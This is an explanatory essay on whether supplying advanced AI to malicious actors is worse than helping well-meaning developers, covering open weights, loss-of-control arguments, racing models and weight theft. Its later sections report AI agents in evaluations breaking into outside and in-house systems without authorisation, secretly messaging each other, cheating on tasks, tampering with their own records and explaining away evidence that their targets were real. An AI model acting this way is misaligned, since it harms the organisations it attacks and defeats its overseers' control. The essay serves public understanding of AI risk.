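# Is it more dangerous to give advanced AI to malicious actors than to help a well-intentioned developer? The "guns to terrorists" argument

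## What is the "guns to terrorists" argument, and what does it compare?

The "guns to terrorists" argument is that giving advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to people who want to do harm cannot make a society safer, any more than giving guns to terrorists would. People use it mostly against companies that publish AI models for anyone to download, and against the idea that wide access protects everybody because most people are decent. The phrase has no known author, and writers have made the same point with fighter jets and nuclear bombs.

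The "guns to terrorists" argument compares giving advanced AI to a malicious actor with helping a well-intentioned developer. A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends serious harm to others. A well-intentioned developer is an organisation that builds advanced AI and sincerely aims to benefit people, whatever its competence or incentives. The help may be money, research, staff or computer chips. Most people's first answer is that giving AI to the malicious actor must be worse, which rests on assumptions about how AI spreads and whom it obeys.

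### Open models, closed models and two kinds of harm

Today's AI models are essentially large files of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term open-weight for models whose weights are publicly available. "Open source" is a stricter term, which Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reserves for models whose makers also publish the training data and the code. A closed model runs only on computers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners. Customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the developer can monitor what they do and withdraw access.

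To keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, developers train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut an account down. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without those filters and can also retrain it, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests. Nobody can recall the weights once they have been downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible for this reason, and it treats misuse of such models as a shared interest between countries.

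Misuse is harm that a person does using an AI system. Loss of control is harm that an AI system does by acting against everyone's wishes, including those of whoever holds it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The gun comparison is about misuse, since a gun has no aims of its own. Aligning a model to its user doesn't prevent misuse, because a model that serves whoever holds it will also serve a terrorist. A developer can instead train a model to refuse certain people or tasks, but the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training.

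### How AI reaches malicious actors

A malicious actor can come by advanced AI in four ways.

- Open release: the attacker downloads published weights, as anyone else may.
- Theft: the attacker copies the weights of a closed model from its developer.
- Sale or gift: someone who holds the weights, or runs a service, supplies a customer whose intentions are known or easy to guess.
- Hosted access: the attacker opens an account on a closed model, conceals the purpose and tries to get round the safeguards.

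Theft connects the two acts, because a well-intentioned developer that cannot guard its weights also supplies them, against its will, to whoever can steal them. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reported that the investor Marc Andreessen described security at the American laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and said Chinese spies could get in by bribing a cleaning crew. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work. Neither man offered evidence, and both had a side in the quarrel, so the exchange is evidence of what insiders were ready to believe about theft by states, but little evidence of what has happened.

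Only a sale or gift to a known attacker resembles handing a gun to a terrorist, because everything supplied goes to the attacker and nothing to the people who might stop him. A general release gives the same file to hospitals, students, security teams and criminals, and the criminals are a small share of the users. It also has benefits that an arms delivery lacks. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If we rejected every release that helps some criminal, we would also have to reject public libraries. The forum post *What am I missing re open source LLMs* makes this point with encyclopedias, the internet and public education, which all make bad people more capable but which almost everyone thinks are worth having.

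The comparison therefore needs adjusting to fit open release. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute adjusts it by applying to the whole world the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In his version, all 8.3 billion people get a very big gun, and everyone trusts the decent majority to win the shoot-out. His argument depends on how destructive the technology is and whether the majority can restrain the few, rather than on anyone choosing to arm a terrorist.

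That shifts the question from openness itself to particular capabilities. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that developers should open-source every model that does not carry risks such as helping someone build an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon. When a model's risks are uncertain, people disagree about who has to prove what. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. The Cato Institute, by contrast, argues that openness is neither better nor worse in itself, and that the greater danger at present is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty.

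### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument against supplying malicious actors has four premises:

1. Some people want to do great harm, and what holds them back is a lack of means.
2. Advanced AI adds to their means.
3. Defenders who have the same AI do not cancel that gain.
4. Withholding the AI really reduces what attackers have.

A rough formula shows how they hang together. Write the harm that a supplier adds as

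N × u × (1 − d) × (1 − r).

Here N is the number of malicious actors whom the supply reaches, and u is the uplift, meaning the extra harm each can be expected to do with the AI compared with the other means available. The share of that extra harm that defenders prevent by using the same AI is d, and r is the probability that the attackers would have got an equivalent elsewhere. Each premise is the claim that one factor is greater than zero. The argument fails if any factor is zero, but making a factor smaller only reduces the danger. If d exceeds 1, as it may, defenders prevent more harm than attackers add, and release makes society safer. The formula is crude because the factors influence one another. For example, an AI that made attacks easier might also tempt more people to attempt them.

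The premise about intentions has some historical support, though not much. Breaking Defense (2026) counts a handful of terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction in recent decades, including the cult Aum Shinrikyo's release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Alexander notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed nobody, and he finds the incompetence reassuring. But if would-be mass killers fail because they lack skill, a capable model might supply it. An objector could reply that such people are too rare to dominate policy, or that more typical terrorists already have the means they need. Guns and explosives kill thousands every year, and Breaking Defense therefore expects terrorists to use AI mostly to improve conventional attacks.

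The second premise is an empirical claim about uplift, and the evidence for it was once weak. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported on an evidence review that grew out of a workshop with Stanford University. The reviewers found very little evidence that openly released language models could help bad actors more than closed models could, or even more than tools that involve no AI. They tested for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible, and this remains the right test. But their finding applied to the models of 2023 and 2024, and by 2026 official opinion had moved. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack is now a credible concern according to developers' own reports and government AI institutes in Britain and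 the United States. That is a judgement about what could happen and does not measure how much attackers gain.

Opposition to the third premise is the best organised. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter for open weights in July 2026, and people on that side argue that well-intentioned people can use open models to defend themselves. They can point to at least one case. *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a Cybernews article, cites an executive at the database company Neo4j, who said that the AI platform Hugging Face defended itself with open models when rogue OpenAI agents broke into it in the summer of 2026, because it could not get access to closed models that were capable enough. The attackers were AI agents rather than malicious people, but a defender needs a usable model in either case. On the other side, *Some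 thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source but raises the concern that defences for computers and infrastructure may keep up with attacks while human bodies, which nobody can patch, stay about as vulnerable to new weapons as they are now.

In this part of the dispute, "security" can mean protection against either bugs or misuse. Open Forum points out that security experts have in mind a terrorist who downloads a model that works perfectly. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that when flaws in an open model are visible to everyone, people can also fix them. That is a sound answer to the worry about bugs, but it doesn't address misuse.

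The objection to the fourth premise is that others are building the same thing anyway, or, in the version Alexander reports, that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Its strength depends on the capability lag, the time between a capability first appearing in the most advanced models and appearing in models that others can obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, and Alexander puts the gap at about six months. If he is right, a developer that keeps its weights closed only delays attackers' access to the capability.

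If all four premises hold, they show that supplying malicious actors does harm. They do not show that it does more harm than helping a well-intentioned developer, because none of them concerns the developer. The comparison also needs the premise that AI will do roughly what a well-intentioned developer wants. People who worry mainly about loss of control deny this. They can accept every premise about terrorists and still reject the ranking, because they think an AI that nobody can control is about as dangerous whoever switches it on.

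### From Dr. Evil to the F-16

Both lines of attack were present when OpenAI was founded in 2015. In May of that year Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, perhaps through a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. In it, Altman reasons from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have supplied the same thing, and does not mention malicious users.

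In December 2015, Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI and gave an interview to the journalist Steven Levy, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015). Altman said that whatever the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that humans contain their bad elements because most humans are good, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell to Dr. Evil. His answer directly denies the premise about defenders. It assumes a favourable offence-defence balance, in which attack is not much easier than defence when both sides have the same technology.

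Alexander replied within days in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which opens with a parable. In 1920 a group of elites, afraid that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from parts of a Model T engine. If the builder makes a mistake, it destroys the hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. Ordinary clumsiness causes the disaster, without any terrorists.

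Alexander's main argument replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will therefore test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers all join Dr. Good. Open publication removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everybody. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil really could use a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would at least be in control of it.

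Alexander's conclusion depends on how fast AI improves and how easy it is to control. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, he grants that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense, since the question is then who holds the many comparable AIs. If AI improves very fast (a "hard takeoff") and is hard to control, he thinks openness risks extinction. He accepts the guns-to-terrorists argument in its plain form only if the takeoff is fast and the AI is well-behaved. In that case, he says, people "actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil" and should not be handing him their research.

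On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, sent Musk the post and asked for his counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk v. Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, restated the worry: if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. This person falls somewhere between Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral, bad enough to ignore the danger but not necessarily trying to cause it. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk answered "Yup". Within a month of making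 the public case for wide access, its proponents had privately accepted that it was temporary. OpenAI (2024) later quoted part of Sutskever's email against Musk's lawsuit, as proof that its mission had never implied open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in every area.

Alexander has since changed his view. In 2026 he explained that he had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with an open model to run a leading laboratory. Progress turned out to need enormous computing power, so someone like Dr. Amoral can download a model today and use it, but cannot improve on it as a leading laboratory could. Alexander now finds misuse by people the more troubling risk from open weights, though he opposes spending political effort on a ban before a first, smaller disaster.

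The weapon comparison featured prominently in MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (February 2024), a debate between Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. Leahy asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet should be open to all, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. The example fits a hostile government better than a lone terrorist, who could do little with the blueprints because building a fighter takes a state's factories. The second question is harder for a defender of openness because it concerns a general tool that could produce many things besides weapons.

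A month later, in the exchange that Confino reported, the investor Vinod Khosla asked Andreessen, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Andreessen answered that "AI isn't nukes, it's math". Leahy's two questions already address that reply. A fighter's blueprints are also only information, but people want to keep them secret because of what a capable reader could build from them.

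## Does the holder's intention matter if nobody can control the AI?

A fighter jet goes where its pilot steers it, so it matters who the pilot is. If nobody can steer an advanced AI, neither a terrorist nor a benevolent laboratory can direct it toward their goals. The danger then comes from building the system at all, and the builder's motives make little difference.

### The argument from loss of control

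Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early version of the argument and addressed it largely to people who mean well. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too soon that they understand it. One source of this false confidence is anthropomorphic bias. People have only ever dealt with human and animal minds, so they take for granted the traits all humans share and expect to find them in a machine. A developer makes this mistake by assuming that a very intelligent system will also be decent.

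Yudkowsky also separated two ways a sincere attempt to build a benevolent AI can go wrong. In a technical failure, the system doesn't work the way its builder thinks it does. In a philosophical failure, the builder gets the system he wanted but wanted the wrong thing, so success helps nobody. Sincerity doesn't protect against either failure, and a technical failure would also thwart a malicious builder, because he can't count on getting the cruelty he intended.

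Seventeen years later the claim had become much blunter. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), define artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their thesis is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds one with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They are not worried about any system that exists now. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare, and his account of its reasoning comes to five steps:

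1. Somebody will build a superintelligence. Companies say they plan to, they stand to profit, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics forbids it.
2. The builders will not understand what they have built, because nobody can read off from a model's billions of weights how it will behave.
3. The system will pursue goals, and they won't be the ones its builders were after.
4. In a conflict with humanity the system would win.
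5. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems will not carry over to the first one strong enough to kill everybody, and a failure at that point leaves no chance to try again.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Yudkowsky and Soares use "goals" to mean the results a system pushes towards, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its queen when doing so helps it win. They expect training for success to produce systems with goals of this kind. They point out that evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and it produced people who crave ice cream. Training that rewards helpfulness could likewise give a system aims that coincided with helpfulness during training but no longer do so afterwards. For the fourth step, they compare a conflict between humans and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting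 a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has yet discovered.

None of the five steps depends on the builder's character. It could matter only at the third, where builders try to give the AI their own goals, kind or cruel, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it will end up with different ones. The exception is a builder who wants everybody dead, who has no need to control what the publisher's description of the book calls "a global suicide bomb". Proof that a superintelligence would kill everyone would stop a well-meaning developer from building it but might encourage that person. So even on the most pessimistic view, intention affects who would knowingly build such a system, though not what happens once it is built.

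### Three places where the argument may fail

Kraus finds the case vivid but unproven. He leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue largely by analogy that alignment is difficult. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and a computer's defences have to hold against an adversary looking for a single gap. Kraus replies that analogies can be found for either side. For instance, nuclear weapons were preceded by lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants. He also doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer supervised natural selection, paused it to check progress, or changed the test.

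Kraus is optimistic mainly because AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it, that an AI clever enough to find the solution unaided would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell right proposals from wrong ones. The last claim is very strong, because it would have to hold for every proposal and every way of testing it. The disagreement depends on whether there is a stage at which an AI is capable enough to help with the research and still safe enough to use for it. If there is, a developer who takes advantage of that stage may end up with a system it can control, while one who rushes past it will not. The developer's intentions would then matter to the extent that they lead to careful work.

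A misaligned superintelligence might also lose. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus reads the story as a list of points where somebody could have stopped Sable. AI companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. Inventing new weapons may take time even for an AI that thinks very fast. Billions of people would resist, perhaps along with billions of other capable AI agents.

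Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate against it. But this reply depends on the claim that alignment is extremely hard. If alignment is only fairly hard, enough of the other agents might stay loyal, and Kraus notes that their alignment need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. His point about security doesn't depend on alignment, and for systems only moderately more capable than people, it is the harder of the two to answer.

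Finally, there may be warnings. In the Sable scenario, the AI's makers do no real safety testing, no government meaningfully regulates AI, and intelligence agencies that notice the cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus thinks this is implausible even today, and more so in a future with AI that strong. He expects visible trouble along the way, which could alarm the public and prompt governments to act, and he expects each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity responds badly to shocks. They also say that tests on an AI too weak to kill anyone can't show how a stronger one will behave, just as tests on Earth can't prove that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the two should differ so sharply. If ability rises smoothly, methods that worked last year have a fair chance of nearly working this year,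 and developers can correct the difference.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the chance of losing control changes the comparison between holders. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Expected harm = c·L + (1 − c)·m·M

Here c is the chance that the holder loses control of the AI, and L is the harm if that happens. m is the chance that a holder who keeps control causes mass harm on purpose, and M is the size of that harm. In this example, L and M are both 1, so the two kinds of catastrophe count equally. The example uses m = 0.5 for a malicious holder and m = 0.001 for a well-meaning one.

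| Chance of losing control (c) | Expected harm, malicious holder | Expected harm, well-meaning holder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.011 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.101 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.501 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 1.06 |

With an AI that almost always obeys, the malicious holder is about 46 times as dangerous. If people lose control of the AI nine times in ten, he is only 6% more dangerous, because neither holder often gets to use it. In this sense intentions "hardly matter". But the absolute gap in the last row is still 0.05, which is more than 400 million expected deaths if one unit of harm is the death of all 8.3 billion people alive. Someone who thinks loss of control is very likely therefore still has a strong reason to keep the AI away from a malicious actor, but a far stronger reason to stop anybody from building it.

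Setting L equal to M, which treats deliberate mass harm as being as bad as loss of control, also favours the guns-to-terrorists argument. Few terrorists want to kill everyone, and fewer could do it. If deliberate mass harm is a hundredth as bad as loss of control, the ratio at c = 0.01 drops from 46 to about 1.5. Someone who thinks loss of control is quite unlikely but would mean extinction can therefore consider the two holders almost equally dangerous.

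The most doubtful assumption is that c, the chance of losing control, is the same for both holders. A careful developer tests more, watches its systems and stops when something looks wrong. If this lowers its c to 0.3 while the malicious holder's stays at 0.9, their expected harms are about 0.30 and 0.95, a ratio of 3.2. Care would then restore part of the difference that the high value of c had removed. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that with present knowledge no amount of care lowers c that far. Others might say that pressure from competitors will keep even a sincere developer from taking enough care.

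c also depends on which AI each of them has. A terrorist with a downloaded model well behind the frontier may have almost no chance of losing control of it in a way that matters. If his c is 0.01, his expected harm is 0.505, nearly all of it deliberate. A well-meaning developer building the most capable system in the world does more expected harm than that once its own c passes about 0.5. The dispute over alignment is about whether any developer is near that figure.

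### Two developers whose agents broke out

In July 2026, two leading developers discovered that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers without instructions from anyone at either company.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended each to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems.

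The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and worked out the next day that its own agents were behind the attack. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure".

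METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they had already worked out the correct answers by cheating. They inferred from a published description of the test that the scorer would check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Several wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway, while others declined to join in.

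Malice toward people played little or no part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they had tried to tamper with their own records. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as a misleading comparison with people. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but the argument from loss of control requires only that an AI pursue a result by means its makers would have forbidden, as these agents did. OpenAI found that the rate of elaborate cheating had risen during one of the model's training runs, that the training had then reinforced the behaviour, and that this may have contributed to the attack. This is a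 small and fairly literal example of the third step, in which rewarding success produces something other than what the developer wanted.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

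The three cases differ in what the models did once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to the public store for software in the Python programming language. The package was there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials it then used. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and then talked itself out of the idea.
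- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic first judged that this was "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and that no model had pursued a goal of its own. By September it took a more serious view and identified two recurring alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude had disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The case of Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. The change matters for the argument because a model that explains away the evidence against finishing its task is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe than an ordinary accident such as a wrongly connected cable.

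Neither incident involved a malicious actor, so in the formula's terms all of the harm came through c. Both companies publicly commit to safety, employ people to work on it and were running the tests partly to decide what safeguards their models needed. The incidents are therefore good evidence that sincere intentions do not ensure control, but weaker evidence about how often control fails. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Both accounts also rely heavily on what the companies chose to share.

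The incidents are weak evidence about superhuman systems. Anthropic's models got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, but they also got in one another's way and spent days preparing to beat a check that did not exist. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it realised what was happening. According to Hindustan Times, a report by a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July attack met only part of that description. But stopping agents that were not trying to survive reveals little about stopping a system that foresaw the attempt. OpenAI's report that some agents gave up on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group comes closest to the book's fears. Those agents were still working towards a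 test score, and their behaviour is not evidence about whether a superintelligence would want humanity gone or could bring that about.

The attack is better evidence on whether warnings come first, and it supports both sides. A warning did come, well before any superhuman AI. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", delayed its largest planned training run and moved staff to safety work, much as Kraus would expect. But agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and although an internal team saw some of them late that month, the people who later handled the security response didn't learn of their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signals and failed to act on them. Kraus had found it unrealistic that people would fail to see an AI behind a cyberattack, but in July OpenAI itself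 took four days from Hugging Face's announcement to make the connection.

OpenAI's findings also bear on whether c can differ between holders. The company had run the tests without many of the protections in its customers' versions. When it later repeated the test with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its existing system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own measurements, made with hindsight, and a more capable model might get past the same protections. But they suggest that, for the models of 2026, the chance of losing control depended a great deal on precautions that OpenAI already had and had not applied to its tests.

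## How can helping a well-intentioned developer do harm?

Giving money, research or staff to a well-intentioned developer can do harm. It can make a race more dangerous, because competing developers may not want to spend time on precautions. The help can also reach people the giver never meant to help, outlast the developer's good intentions, or leave one company with more power than anyone should have.

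### Racing

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first very powerful AI. None of the teams in the model wants a disaster, but they take risks because caution slows them down.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability determines who wins, so a team gains very little by skipping precautions.

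Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

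s = µ/(e·n),

and if µ is at least e·n, every team chooses total safety. More teams and more enmity both make the winner less careful.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

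Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Extra teams usually add danger too, but they make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. This exception offers little reassurance, because at an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

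In the model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Helping the leader widens its lead and allows it to be more careful, while helping the runner-up narrows that lead and makes the leader less careful, even if the runner-up is well-intentioned. A donor who founds a new, well-meaning laboratory usually adds a team. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

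The model leaves out a lot. It has one winner and one possible disaster, and every precaution slows a developer by a fixed amount. Real developers release one system after another and can learn from accidents, and some say that safety helps them compete.

### What leaves the laboratory

Some of the help given to a careful laboratory also reaches others. Rivals can copy its published methods, and spies can steal its models' weights. Competitors can also distil a model, which means training another model on its outputs, with only the access an ordinary customer has.

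In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) pointed out that model weights are trivially easy to copy, and that people skilled in blackmail, bribery and deception know how to get such things. Developers' own statements support him. Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting weights when it explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*,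 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. These sources don't measure how much has leaked, but they show that a leading developer doesn't think it can contain its work alone.

Malicious actors can also become customers. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that a militant group in northern Yemen asked Claude for help programming the guidance of its rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of the requests but answered some. After a guided rocket failed a test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. The group did not succeed in developing the weapons, and the safeguards seem to have hindered it, but a careful company's product still reached people the company would never have chosen to supply.

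Safety methods also spread, but only to people willing to use them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy in 2023, and that the principles behind such policies later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. A thief or an unscrupulous rival, however, can take the capability without the safeguards.

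### When the developer's aims change

Howard predicted that organisations founded to develop AI for society's benefit would soon join "the corporate profit-chasing machinery" as they grew and came under managers skilled at making profits. He also expected that people who crave power but cannot get a model's weights would seek senior jobs at the organisations that have them. A donor who supports a developer because of its current leaders also helps whoever replaces them, because the new leaders will be able to use the same data centres and research.

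Anthropic now faces this kind of pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was beating OpenAI commercially, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential $30 trillion market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its shares were trading by the end of November. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit, but its new shareholders will still expect a return. In a January 2026 essay reviewed by Quartz, Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

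A developer's own government may also press it to drop limits it sincerely intends to keep. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* mentions tension between Anthropic and American defence officials over the safeguards on its models.

### Power that nobody chose to give

Even a developer whose aims never change may end up with too much power. Howard's main argument starts from the gap between a closed model's customers, who can use it only through a restricted service, and the developer's staff, who have the full weights. Staff can retrain the model, study its insides and use it without limits. They can also build the next model faster, so the gap grows. Rules that confine powerful models to approved companies would widen it further. If most of what people read and write passed through one secret model, its owner could "shape what people believe, how people act". Howard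 thinks the owners of such models could become more powerful than any state, and he notes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation.

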